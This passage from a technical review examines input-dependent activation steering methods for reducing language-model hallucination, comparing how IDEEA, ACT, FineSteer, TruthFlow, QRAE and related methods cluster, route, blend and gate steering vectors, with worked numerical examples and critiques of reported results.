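IDEEA keeps the first pairing. The two vectors average to (1.5, 1) under either pairing, because the average vector is always the average of the truthful centres minus the average of the false ones. The pairing only affects how far the individual vectors are from that average.

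With six clusters there are 720 pairings, few enough for a computer to check all of them. For more clusters, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the pairing whose vectors agree most with the average vector, which a standard algorithm can find quickly. They equate this average with the ordinary difference of means. That is correct if the clusters within each pool are equal in size, which K-means doesn't guarantee.

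The objective is in tension with IDEEA's premise that different inputs need different directions, because it selects the way of linking the clusters that comes closest to having a single direction. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that all the clusters describe the same concept, so the vectors should be coherent.

TruthfulQA offers more direct evidence about which truthful and false clusters to pair. Each question has both truthful and false answers, so one could count how often questions with false answers in cluster $j$ have truthful answers in cluster $i$. Unlike difference vectors, IDEEA discards the link between answers to the same question. This lets it use data in which truthful and false examples come from different questions.

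Wang and colleagues tested the pairing by comparing the "nearest-cluster" version of IDEEA with a variant that has no pairing. The nearest-cluster version finds the single centre nearest to an activation and steers the activation by the vector paired with that centre. The variant finds the nearest truthful centre and the nearest false centre, and steers by the vector from the false centre to the truthful one. In the example, an activation at (0.3, 1.4) is nearest to the false centre (1, 0) and the truthful centre (1, 4), so the variant would steer it by (0, 4), which the chosen pairing rules out. The nearest-cluster version would steer it by (2, 1).

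Without pairing, True\*Info (scored from 0 to 1) was lower on all six models, by 0.033 on average and by up to 0.066. This effect is small, and the unpaired variant's scores had standard deviations of 0.039 to 0.117 across different parts of the test data. All six models also answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. The unpaired variant beat IDEEA's other version, "min-perp", which uses the same pairing but selects the vector that best aligns with the activation, on three of the six models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). How a method selects a vector therefore seems to matter about as much as whether it pairs the clusters.

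The ablation also changes both the pairing and the selection rule, since removing the pairing requires a new rule. A cleaner test would keep the nearest-cluster rule and pair the centres at random.

A softer alternative lets each cluster have several partners. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines one such method, CHaRS, which uses optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total transport cost. The resulting plan specifies how much of each cluster in one set goes to each cluster in the other. A cluster's steering vector runs from its centre to the weighted average of its destinations. A setting called the regulariser controls how widely the plan spreads each cluster.

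If the plan in the example spread both false clusters evenly over both truthful ones, the target for each would be (2, 2.5). The vectors would be (1, 2.5) and (2, −0.5), which again average to (1.5, 1). In general, the average of the vectors weighted by cluster size equals the ordinary difference of means, so a router that ignored the input and used those weights would produce the same single vector as before. As *One Vector or Many?* points out, a clustered method of this kind can differ from single-vector steering only where the mixing weights differ from the cluster sizes.

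### How many vectors to store

ACT uses two clusters with its smaller training set and three with its larger one. For IDEEA, Wang and colleagues tried every number from two to six. On Llama 2 7B, the gains were modest with few clusters and peaked at five or six, so the best number for that model could be above six. IDEEA beat Inference-Time Intervention at every number of clusters, but this is a weak comparison because Inference-Time Intervention scored below the unsteered model (0.509 against 0.567).

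Other models usually did best with fewer clusters. Across six models and two selection rules, the best setting had two or three clusters in eight of twelve cases. For Gemma 2 9B, the best number was six with min-perp and two with nearest-cluster. The number of clusters looks more like an ordinary tuning parameter, which interacts with the steering strength and the number of heads, than a count of the kinds of truthful answer a model represents. Such a count shouldn't depend so much on the selection rule.

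The amount of data also limits the number. Wang and colleagues found that extra clusters gave ACT further gains as the training set grew. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that $N$ questions fall into $K$ equal groups, group $c$ needs the vector $t_c$, and each question adds noise of typical length $\sigma$. If $\bar t$ is the average of the $t_c$, the expected squared errors for that group are

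$$\text{one vector: } \|t_c - \bar t\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{one per group: } \frac{K\sigma^2}{N}$$

The factor $K$ appears because each group's own vector averages over only $N/K$ questions. Splitting pays when

$$\|t_c - \bar t\|^2 > \frac{(K-1)\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

If the noise is three times as long as $\bar t$, then with three groups and 408 questions, $t_c$ must differ from $\bar t$ by at least 21% of $\bar t$'s length. With 40 questions, the threshold is 67% for three groups and 47% for two. These figures assume that each question's group is already known, so real thresholds should be higher. The calculation also describes averages, whereas ACT trains probes, but the probes have the same shortage of examples.

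In Truth Forest, by contrast, Chen and colleagues report that extra directions helped most when data was scarce. Each probe trains on all the data, so adding one doesn't leave less for the others. But averaged over several settings, True\*Info rose from 37.2% with one direction to 41.1% with three, then fell to 37.5% with six.

Automatic methods for choosing the number have not done well. Wang and colleagues tried one for IDEEA, based on the silhouette score. For each activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is the average of

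$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Each head used whichever numbers of truthful and false clusters scored best. Since these could differ, one-to-one pairing was no longer possible, so the fair comparison is with the unpaired variant that has a fixed number. Automatic choice did worse than that variant on all six models, by 0.041 on average and by 0.086 on Gemma 2 2B.

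Wang and colleagues conclude that letting the number of clusters vary exposes the method to noise in the clustering. The result may also reflect how the numbers were chosen. They chose the fixed number by its True\*Info score on a tuning set, and the varying numbers by silhouette score, which measures only how neatly the activations separate. The neatest clusters may follow topic or wording and be of little use for steering.

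FineSteer also chooses the number of clusters automatically, using the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between cluster centres with the spread inside clusters. Weng and colleagues don't report what number it chose. Neither index is defined for a single cluster, so both always recommend at least two, and only comparing steering results can show whether one vector would be enough.

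### How much data the vectors need

These methods need little data compared with model training. Wang and colleagues train ACT on either 40 or 408 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. FineSteer uses 408 for hallucination, and IDEEA uses half the benchmark, reserving a fifth of that half for choosing heads. The methods also need little computation. Collecting activations for IDEEA takes about five minutes on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model, and clustering and pairing run on a CPU. Training FineSteer on Llama 3 8B took under two minutes. Writing questions with reliable true and false answers takes the most effort.

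Forty questions, about one for each TruthfulQA category, are very few to divide into groups, and some of ACT's clusters in this setting contained only one or two examples. Wang and colleagues therefore upsampled the data, creating more training examples by taking activations from the last 10% of each answer's tokens. In the larger setting, they used only the final token.

Upsampling gives the probe more activations but no new questions, and neighbouring tokens in one answer have similar activations. Two questions have about 15 answers in total. A probe with 128 weights can almost always separate 15 points perfectly, even if their labels are random, so the direction it learns may have little to do with truth.

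Choosing heads is just as unreliable for a small cluster. If a fifth of the answers are set aside to measure the probes' accuracy, a cluster with two questions has only three answers for this. A probe that guesses at random gets all three right one time in eight. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so if every probe guessed, about 128 would score perfectly, far more than the 24 heads ACT keeps.

ACT still improved truthfulness in the 40-question setting, but this is weak evidence that using several vectors helps. That setting used two clusters, and when one holds only two questions, the probes for the other 38 are nearly the same as those a single-vector method would train on all 40. The 408-question setting is a much better test because its three clusters average 136 questions each.

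## Choosing and blending the vectors for each input

The same stored vectors can give quite different pushes, depending on how a method combines them. Suppose the vector set holds three vectors of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the router gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 for some input. Softmax turns these scores into mixing weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the blend is

$$0.665\,(1, 0) + 0.245\,(0, 1) + 0.090\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.611,\ 0.317)$$

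A router could instead use only the highest-scoring vector, or keep the two highest-scoring vectors and apply softmax to their scores. A method without a router could average all three vectors. ACT weights each vector by one minus the truthfulness score from its cluster's probe, so probe scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 give weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Rule | Mixing weights | Resulting push | Length | Angle from (1, 0) |
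|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0° |
| Softmax over the best two | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.78 | 20° |
| Softmax over all three | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.611, 0.317) | 0.69 | 27° |
| Plain average | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (0.133, 0.600) | 0.61 | 77° |
| ACT-style sum | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | (0.74, 0.38) | 0.83 | 27° |

Full softmax and the ACT-style sum push in almost the same direction here, but the ACT-style push is 21% longer. Blending changes the length of the push as well as its direction, because

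$$\Big\|\sum_k w_k v_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k\,(v_j \cdot v_k)$$

When the weights are positive and sum to one, a blend of unit vectors is shorter than one unless the vectors all point the same way. Softmax weights therefore produce weaker steering when the scores are close than when one score dominates. This is a side effect of the formula, though weaker steering could be useful when the scores are close. Because the same steering strength multiplies every blend, a strength that suits inputs with one dominant score may be too low for the rest. Rescaling every blend to a fixed length would remove the effect.

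The plain average deserves more attention as a baseline. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built nine steering vectors against social bias, each tuned on one type of bias such as age or race, and then averaged them. They tested three models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. The average scored higher than the individual vector on that vector's own type of bias in 19 of 27 comparisons, so a router that always selected the matching vector would usually have done worse than the average.

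The advantage was clearest for Mistral 7B (eight of nine types) and disappeared for Qwen 2.5 7B (four of nine). It also depended on building the vectors separately. When Siddique and colleagues extracted one vector from all the training data pooled together, Mistral's accuracy fell to 40.5%, compared with 53.6% unsteered and 69.3% with the averaged vectors. Bias vectors may have more in common than hallucination vectors do, so the result may not apply to hallucination. Even so, a router should beat both a single vector from pooled data and the plain average of the vectors it routes between before we conclude that it helps.

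### Choosing at every token

ACT adds every cluster's vector at once. Write $p_{c,l,j}$ for the probe of cluster $c$ at head $j$ of layer $l$, and $v_{c,l,j}$ for the matching steering vector, which is zero if the cluster didn't select that head. The update is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{j} Q_{l,j}\Big(a_{l,j} + \alpha \sum_{c=1}^{C} \big(1 - p_{c,l,j}(a_{l,j}) + \beta\big)\, v_{c,l,j}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $\beta$ is a constant added to every weight. In the equation that Wang and colleagues print for ACT, the activation $a_{l,j}$ is inside the sum over clusters. With three clusters, that would triple every head's activation even at a steering strength of zero, so the version above is almost certainly what they meant.

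ACT's default steering vector is the probe's weight vector $\theta$, and one minus the probe's score is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-\langle\theta, a\rangle)$. ACT therefore adds more of a vector the more the activation $a$ points against it.

These weights don't depend on which cluster a question belongs to. Each probe was trained to separate true from false answers only within its own cluster, so its score for a question from another cluster may be unreliable. If all three probes returned 0.5, ACT (with $\beta = 0$) would add half of each vector, which is 1.5 times their average. ACT mixes vectors only at heads selected for more than one cluster. Three clusters with 24 heads each could share all their heads or none, so ACT may steer anywhere from 24 to 72 heads. At a head selected for only one cluster, the router can change the strength of the steering but not its direction.

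IDEEA selects a single vector at each head. Its nearest-cluster rule uses the vector paired with the centre closest to the activation. The min-perp rule tries to change the direction of the activation as little as possible, on the assumption that direction carries meaning. It selects the vector with the smallest component at right angles to the activation:

$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v \in V^{*}} \Big\| v - \frac{v \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\,a \Big\|$$

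The two rules can select different vectors. In the earlier example, where IDEEA stored the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), nearest-cluster selects (2, 1) for an activation at (0.3, 1.4). The perpendicular component of (2, 1) has length 1.75, compared with 0.77 for (1, 1), so min-perp selects (1, 1).

Min-perp follows nearly the opposite logic to ACT, since it favours vectors that the activation already points along. Wang and colleagues describe it in the IDEEA paper as choosing the best-aligned vector, but the formula would also select a vector pointing exactly opposite to the activation, because that vector has no perpendicular component either. It also favours shorter vectors unless they are first scaled to the same length. Choosing the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the activation would avoid both problems.

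IDEEA chooses a vector separately at every head and token. K-means runs separately at each head, so two heads can assign the same token to unrelated groups. A small change in the activation can also switch a head from one vector to another in the middle of an answer. The pairing step reduces the effect of such a switch by keeping each head's vectors similar. ACT instead clusters questions, so its clusters are the same at every head.

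Steering at an early layer creates another problem for routers that read activations during generation. It changes the activations that later layers receive, but the routers' cluster centres and probes come from an unsteered model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this drift may make IDEEA's clusters fit poorly at later heads, and suggest combining their method with steering at a single layer. ACT should have the same problem because it also steers heads in many layers.

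### Choosing once per question

FineSteer computes its weights once per question, from the activation $h_q$ that summarises it. Its router uses the same kind of calculation as an attention head:

$$w(q) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_K C)^{\top}(W_Q h_q)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Each column of $C$ is a prototype, the average of one cluster of difference vectors. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the question's activation into a list of $d_k$ numbers, and $W_K$ does the same for each prototype. A prototype's score is the dot product of its list with the question's, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the scores from growing with $d_k$.

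Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every prototype contributes to every answer. Weng and colleagues chose this because they expect a single question to need several kinds of correction at once. The prototypes mix less when their scores are further apart. Doubling the scores in the first example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the largest weight from 0.665 to 0.867, and halving them lowers it to 0.506. Training can produce anything from near-equal weights to nearly all the weight on one prototype. FineSteer then adds its residual, the learned combination of principal components.

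MoSV takes the sparse approach, training a lightweight router to select one or more vectors for each prompt and combine them. Mixture models usually do this by keeping only the highest few scores, as in the table's best-two row. Sparse routing prevents the many irrelevant vectors with small weights from diluting the steering effect, but omitting a useful vector does more harm than giving it too little weight.

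A router that takes only the question as input can't adjust the steering as the answer develops. If the model starts with a correct claim and then invents a detail, FineSteer still applies the vector it computed before the first word. ACT and IDEEA could adjust to the invented detail, but they rely on a noisier signal, the activation of a single token at a single head.

In Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering, their method for models that take images as well as text, Yin and colleagues use the meaning of a question for routing as well as for grouping. Alongside the vector for each of their four clusters, they store a key, the average embedding of the cluster's questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and here it comes from a separate model, a sentence transformer. For a new question $T$, the router retrieves the vector whose key has the highest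 cosine similarity to the question's embedding $E(T)$:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i\ \cos\big(E(T),\ \mathrm{key}_i\big)$$

The method also adds a visual vector, which is the same for every input and should make the model rely more on the image. To build it, Yin and colleagues ran an object detector on each image and gave the model the clean image with a sentence listing the detected objects. They then gave it a noisy version of the image with a sentence listing absent objects, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. At each head, the update is

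$$a' = a + \alpha\, M_f D_f + \beta\, M_v D_v$$

where $D_f$ is the retrieved truthfulness vector, $D_v$ is the visual vector, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. The masks $M_f$ and $M_v$ are 1 at the heads where the corresponding vector is largest and 0 elsewhere. In LLaVA 1.5, the largest truthfulness differences were mostly in layer 30 and the largest visual differences in layer 31, so the two vectors act mainly at different heads.

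With this method, LLaVA 1.5's total on four parts of the MME benchmark (existence, count, position and colour) rose from 565 to 660 out of a possible 800. The gain is the combined effect of the retrieved vector and the visual vector. The router's only input is the text, so the same question about two different images retrieves the same truthfulness vector. This matters most for captioning. Yin and colleagues report 20.2% less hallucination on CHAIR, a benchmark in which the model captions 500 images. If every image came with the same request, the router retrieved the same vector for all of them, and the improvement did not come from choosing between vectors.

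### What trains the router

IDEEA and Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering don't train a router, and ACT trains only its probes. FineSteer learns its router and its residual together. For $M$ training questions with difference vectors $\delta_i$, it minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| v(q_i) - \delta_i \big\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \|\Theta\|^2$$

where $v(q_i)$ is the full steering vector for question $i$ and $\Theta$ contains all the learned weights. The second term discourages large weights. Nothing in this objective measures whether the steered model gives a true answer. The model generates no text during router training, and the router succeeds if it predicts how the activation would differ between a true and a false answer.

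When questions with similar activations have different difference vectors, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of those vectors. If the activations contained no information about which correction a question needs, the best prediction would always be the overall average, and FineSteer would become single-vector steering. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. If half of a group of similar questions need (1, 0) and the other half need (0, 1), the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 instead of 1.

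The objective also counts errors in all directions equally, which is less helpful. If the form of the answer contributes a component of length 3 to the difference vectors and truth contributes one of length 1, predicting the form component perfectly reduces the loss nine times as much as predicting the truth component perfectly. A router could therefore fit the training vectors well by learning which questions have short answers.

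The training set is also small, with only 408 questions. In Llama 3 8B, the activation $h_q$ has 4,096 numbers, so a single row of $W_Q$ has ten times as many weights as there are training questions. The penalty on large weights helps, but the router can still pick up accidental patterns in the training set. The fixed rules in ACT and IDEEA are less prone to this, but no training step will correct their assumptions about which vector suits an activation if those assumptions are wrong.

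One remedy would be to hold the vectors fixed and train the router to choose mixing weights that raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. This takes more computation, because each training step has to run the language model with steering and backpropagate through it, whereas FineSteer can record all its activations in advance. QRAE, which adjusts one global vector for each query, does backpropagate through the steered model.

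### When the vectors overlap

Adding vectors that share a component counts that component more than once. If each stored vector is a shared part $t$ plus a part $u_k$ of its own, then

$$\sum_k w_k v_k = \Big(\sum_k w_k\Big)\, t + \sum_k w_k u_k$$

Softmax weights sum to one, so the part that the vectors share is always added with a total weight of one. ACT's weights can sum to anything between 0 and the number of clusters, plus the contribution of $\beta$. Going from two clusters to three can therefore increase the steering along $t$ by about half at heads that all the clusters share, even if the third cluster adds nothing new. Comparing different numbers of clusters is fair only if the steering strength is tuned separately for each.

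Overlap causes more trouble when the vectors serve different goals. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) gives the example of steering Qwen 2.5 to be both helpful and unbiased. When both vectors act on every token with equal strength, the push towards helpfulness dominates and the answers become more biased. The paper's method, MAT-Steer, gives each attribute its own gate, which depends on the token:

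$$h' = h + \sum_k \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\langle g_k, h\rangle + b_k\big)\, v_k$$

Here $g_k$ and $b_k$ are learned. Unlike softmax weights, the gates don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be open at one token and nearly closed at the next. Training penalizes gates that open where they aren't needed. It also penalizes overlap between the vectors, which pushes them towards right angles. After steering, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original length, so only its direction changes.

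Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, leave the vectors as they are and correct the weights. For vectors of length one, they calculate the matrix of overlaps $G$, whose entries are $G_{jk} = v_j \cdot v_k$. If a user requests weights $w$ and the method simply adds $\sum_k w_k v_k$, the push along $v_j$ is

$$v_j \cdot \sum_k w_k v_k = \sum_k G_{jk} w_k$$

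and not the requested $w_j$. Using the weights $G^{-1}w$ instead makes the push along every $v_j$ exactly $w_j$.

Take (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which have an overlap of 0.8, and suppose the user wants a push of 1 along (0, 1) and none along (−0.6, 0.8). Adding (0, 1) alone also pushes 0.8 along the other vector. The correction gives

$$G^{-1}w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

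and the push becomes 2.78 (0, 1) − 2.22 (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.33, 1). This pushes exactly 1 along the first vector and 0 along the second, but its length is 1.67. The more the vectors overlap, the longer the corrected push, and with an overlap of 0.95 the length would be 3.2. If one vector is a combination of the others, as with the three two-dimensional vectors in the table, $G$ has no inverse and no exact correction exists.

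Pan and colleagues tested the correction on climate questions, steering towards one of four values at a time: accuracy, economics and technology, social justice, or obligations to future generations. A language model judged whether each steered answer emphasised a value more than the unsteered answer did. Their score was the rate at which this happened for the intended value, minus the average rate for the other three. On Llama 3.2 3B, the correction raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the average rate for the other values, which fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the rate for the intended value rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score for the same type of vector rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

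Accuracy was one of the four values, but the judge rated how much an answer emphasised accuracy, not whether the answer was correct. These results therefore don't show that the correction reduces hallucination. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a single shared component accounted for 70.8% of the variance of the vectors, and the correction removed it because it raised all four values together. Applied to a set of truthfulness vectors, the correction could do harm, because the component they share may be the truth direction itself.

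IDEEA's vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) show how the correction could cause problems. Their average is (1.5, 1), and (2, 1) is only about 7 degrees from it. If the router selected (2, 1) and the method then applied the correction, the push would have to be at right angles to (1, 1), which would leave it about 79 degrees from the average and more than three times its original length. IDEEA deliberately chooses vectors that point in similar directions, whereas MAT-Steer penalises that similarity. Both choices make sense because IDEEA's vectors all serve one goal and MAT-Steer's serve several.

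The correction looks more promising for protecting other behaviours. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a vector for each behaviour a user wants to leave unchanged and setting its weight to zero. Someone steering for truthfulness could add a refusal vector so that the steering doesn't also make the model decline to answer. The blended truthfulness vector would stay a single entry in $G$, so the correction would remove only the part of its shared component that overlaps with refusal.

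FineSteer needs less explicit correction for overlap between vectors because its training compares the complete blend with a target. Without the softmax constraint, the weights that bring a blend closest to a difference vector $\delta$ are $G^{-1}D^{\top}\delta$, where the columns of $D$ are the stored vectors and $G$ is the matrix of their overlaps. These weights already account for overlap through $G^{-1}$. Softmax restricts the prototype weights to positive values, but the coefficients of the principal components can be negative, which can partly compensate for this restriction.

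Pan and colleagues also compared ways of building the vectors. Those made from average differences in activation overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85, while probe weights overlapped by less than 0.20. If ACT's probes behave similarly, using their weights as steering vectors would reduce interference. Without correction, probe vectors achieved a difference of 5.8 points, almost the same as the 5.9 for average differences. These results don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that their probe directions are causally inert. The comparison with ACT is only suggestive, because Pan and colleagues' probes detected whether a question involved a value, while ACT's distinguish true from false answers.

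### Generating a vector for each query

The main rival to storing a few vectors is to produce a new one for each question. TruthFlow does this with flow matching, a technique from image generation that trains a neural network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. In TruthFlow, the starting point is the activation $h_q$ at the question's last token, and the end point is the question's difference vector $d_q$. Training uses points on the straight line between them,

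$$z_t = t\,d_q + (1 - t)\,h_q, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and teaches a network $u_\phi$ to predict the velocity along that line:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\| (d_q - h_q) - u_\phi(t, z_t) \big\|^2$$

If $h_q$ is (4, 2) and $d_q$ is (1, 0), the velocity is constant at (−3, −2), and the halfway point is (2.5, 1). For a new question, the end point is unknown, so the method starts at $h_q$ and uses the network to estimate the velocity. It takes a small step at that velocity, estimates the velocity again, and repeats until $t = 1$. The point it reaches is the predicted difference vector $\hat d_q$.

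TruthFlow gives each question exactly one vector because its flow starts from the question's own activation, $h_q$, whereas image flow models start from random noise and can produce many different images. Its objective is close to FineSteer's. At $t = 0$, the network's best prediction is the average difference vector for questions with that activation, minus $h_q$. A single step covering the whole distance would therefore give that average, which ordinary regression would also predict. The flow can do better only if its later steps separate corrections that the average would merge. A direct comparison with a regression network of the same size would test whether they do.

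For TruthFlow, Wang and colleagues then filter noise out of the predicted vector. They apply singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to PCA, to the training difference vectors and keep the top $k$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$. They then project the prediction onto them:

$$v(q) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \langle u_m, \hat d_q\rangle\, u_m$$

The method adds this vector, multiplied by the steering strength, at every token of one layer.

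After this projection, TruthFlow resembles a mixture, because every vector it produces is a combination of the same $k$ stored directions, with weights that depend on the question. FineSteer's residual has the same form. TruthFlow differs from ACT and MoSV in that its weights can be negative and of any size, and its directions are axes of variation rather than cluster averages. Whether clusters help is therefore a separate question from whether steering should depend on the input.

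Both approaches run almost as fast as a method with a fixed steering vector. Weng and colleagues measured 40.43 milliseconds per token for FineSteer and 40.49 for TruthFlow, compared with 40.38 for the fixed-vector method on the same GPU. TruthFlow took 43 seconds longer to train on Llama 3 8B. Since these times are so similar, the choice between the two should depend on how well they steer.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, introduced QRAE, which decides for each query both where to steer and how to adjust the vector. Most methods that steer attention heads use the same heads for every question. QRAE trains a small network to predict a sensitivity score for each head from the query's activation there, and steers the 48 heads with the highest scores. The training target for a head is

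$$\hat s = \frac{\|\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}\|^2}{\sigma^{+} + \sigma^{-} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the mean activations for the question's true and false answers, $\sigma^{+}$ and $\sigma^{-}$ are their variances, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is high when true and false answers form compact groups that are far apart. It also sets the steering strength at that head.

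For the direction, QRAE starts with each head's global vector, the usual average difference. A second network takes this vector and the current activation and outputs an adjusted vector. Its training rewards an adjustment by how much it changes the probability of an answer $a$ to the question $q$:

$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{P(a \mid q,\ \text{adjusted vector})}{P(a \mid q,\ \text{global vector})}$$

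The loss pushes the average reward of true answers above that of false ones, and the reward of the dataset's best answer above the average for true answers. This resembles direct preference optimization, a common method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse replies. The loss is closer to the goal of reducing hallucination than FineSteer's objective is, because it depends on how steering changes the model's output. However, it still uses answers from the dataset, not answers generated by the steered model.

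The adjustment network's input also differs between training and use. During training, the network takes activations from a complete true or false answer, and Liao and colleagues then measure how its output changes the probability of that same answer. When the model answers a new question, there is no finished answer to supply those activations. The paper is also inconsistent about false answers. Liao and colleagues describe the vectors computed from these answers' activations as making hallucinations more likely, but minimising the printed loss makes hallucinations less likely, which fits the method's purpose.

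On Llama 3 8B Instruct, QRAE raised True\*Info from 62.0% to 85.1%, and Liao and colleagues measured 72.6% for ACT in the same comparison. Choosing heads per query alone gave 74.2%, and adjusting the vectors alone gave 83.3%. Choosing heads per query added only 1.8 points once the vectors were adjusted, so most of the gain came from the preference-trained adjustment.

That adjustment differs from ordinary steering because it depends on the query and learns from answer probabilities. Training a single fixed vector with the same objective could separate the effects of these two differences. Weng and colleagues tested a similar method, BiPO, which trains one global vector on preferences. It raised Llama 3 8B's share of truthful answers from 45.5% to 48.9%, less than the 50.4% that Inference-Time Intervention achieved without preference training. For Qwen2.5 7B, BiPO slightly lowered the share.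 The setups differ, but these results suggest that preference training alone doesn't explain QRAE's result.

Some of what QRAE learns is specific to the dataset. Liao and colleagues measured MC1, the share of multiple-choice questions for which the model ranks the correct answer first. Training on TruthfulQA raised MC1 by 24.2 points on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. Training directly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA raised their scores by 17.2 and 14.5 points. On these ordinary factual questions, training on TruthfulQA therefore produced less than a third of the gain from direct training.

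## Deciding when and how strongly to steer

A softmax router can't turn steering off, because its weights are positive and sum to one. FineSteer's router, for example, returns a blend of prototypes for an arithmetic problem just as it does for a question about a popular myth. Many inputs need no correction. Even on TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to provoke mistakes, Weng and colleagues found that unsteered Llama 3 8B answered 45% of questions truthfully. A method with such a router needs a gate to leave these inputs unsteered.

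### FineSteer's gate

FineSteer's gate measures how closely a new query resembles the training queries that needed correction. Describing everything else people might ask would take far more data, so Weng and colleagues describe only the queries to steer. They subtract the average activation $\mu$ of these queries from each one, apply PCA, and keep the first few directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. For a new query with activation $h_q$, the gate computes

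$$s = \frac{\|V^{\top}(h_q - \mu)\|^2}{\|h_q - \mu\|^2}$$

This is the share of the centred activation's squared length, or energy, that lies in the subspace of the training queries. If the centred activation is (3, 1, 1) and the subspace is the first axis, the share is 9/11, or about 0.82.

The gate compares this share with a threshold taken from the training queries' own shares. With a cutoff quantile $\epsilon$ of 0.05, about 95% of them lie above the threshold. At or above it, the gate is fully open. Below it, the gate is

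$$g = \left(\frac{\hat F(s)}{\epsilon}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where $\hat F(s)$ is the fraction of training queries whose share is no higher than $s$. If that fraction is 0.02 and the exponent $\gamma$ is 2, the gate is (0.02/0.05)² = 0.16, so FineSteer adds the steering vector at 16% of its usual strength. A query that scores below every training query gets no steering at all.

When examples of general queries are available, a supervised version can replace the threshold with

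$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w s + b)$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $g$ is near 1 for queries that need correction and near 0 for general ones. For example, with $w = 20$ and $b = -14$, a share of 0.82 gives a gate of 0.91 and a share of 0.6 gives 0.12. By default, the experiments used a soft gate trained on general queries, which is consistent with this trained version. The paper's pseudocode instead sets the soft gate equal to $s$, so a general query with a share of 0.3 would still receive 30% of the steering.

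The energy share doesn't measure how far a query lies from the average training query. A centred activation of (30, 10, 10) also scores 0.82, although it is ten times as far from that average. One at (0.1, 0.3, 0.3) is almost identical to the average and scores only 0.05. The directions that PCA keeps may also reflect topic or length, and unrelated queries can vary along them too. The logistic version has the same problems, because $s$ is its only input.

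On Qwen2.5 7B, removing the gate raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 54.3% to 54.8%, a difference of about two of the 409 test questions. The gate therefore doesn't make answers more truthful, but it helps on queries such as arithmetic problems, where steering without it does severe damage. Weng and colleagues studied this benefit while defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get unsafe answers out of a model. Jailbreaks look very different from school maths problems, whereas a factual question that the model will get wrong may look just like one that it will get right.

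### Adjusting the strength token by token

FineSteer sets its gate before the model generates the first word. Other methods vary the strength from token to token. ACT and MAT-Steer do this for each of their stored vectors. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) introduce DSAS, a gate that can be added to any existing steering method. *Steering When Necessary* introduces Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), which goes back and rewrites an answer when it detects signs that the answer is false.

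| Method | Input to the gate | What the gate controls | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | One head's activation at the current token | Each cluster's vector at that head | True\*Info from 23.1% to 42.3% (LLaMA-7B) |
| MAT-Steer | One token's activation at one layer | Each attribute's vector at that token | TruthfulQA multiple-choice score from 49.9% to 61.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| DSAS | One token's activation at each steered layer | All steering of that token at that layer | Toxicity score from 29.4% to 9.8% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
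| FASB | 24 heads' activations at the newest token | All steering from ten tokens back | True\*Info from 66.5% to 80.6% (Llama 2 7B Chat) |

ACT multiplies each vector by one minus its probe's truthfulness score, plus a constant. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this rule separately from the effect of using several vectors. The rule raised True\*Info from 27.6% to 29.7% with one vector per head, and from 40.4% to 42.3% with several. Moving from one vector to several at constant strength added 12.8 points, so most of ACT's gain does not come from adjusting the strength.

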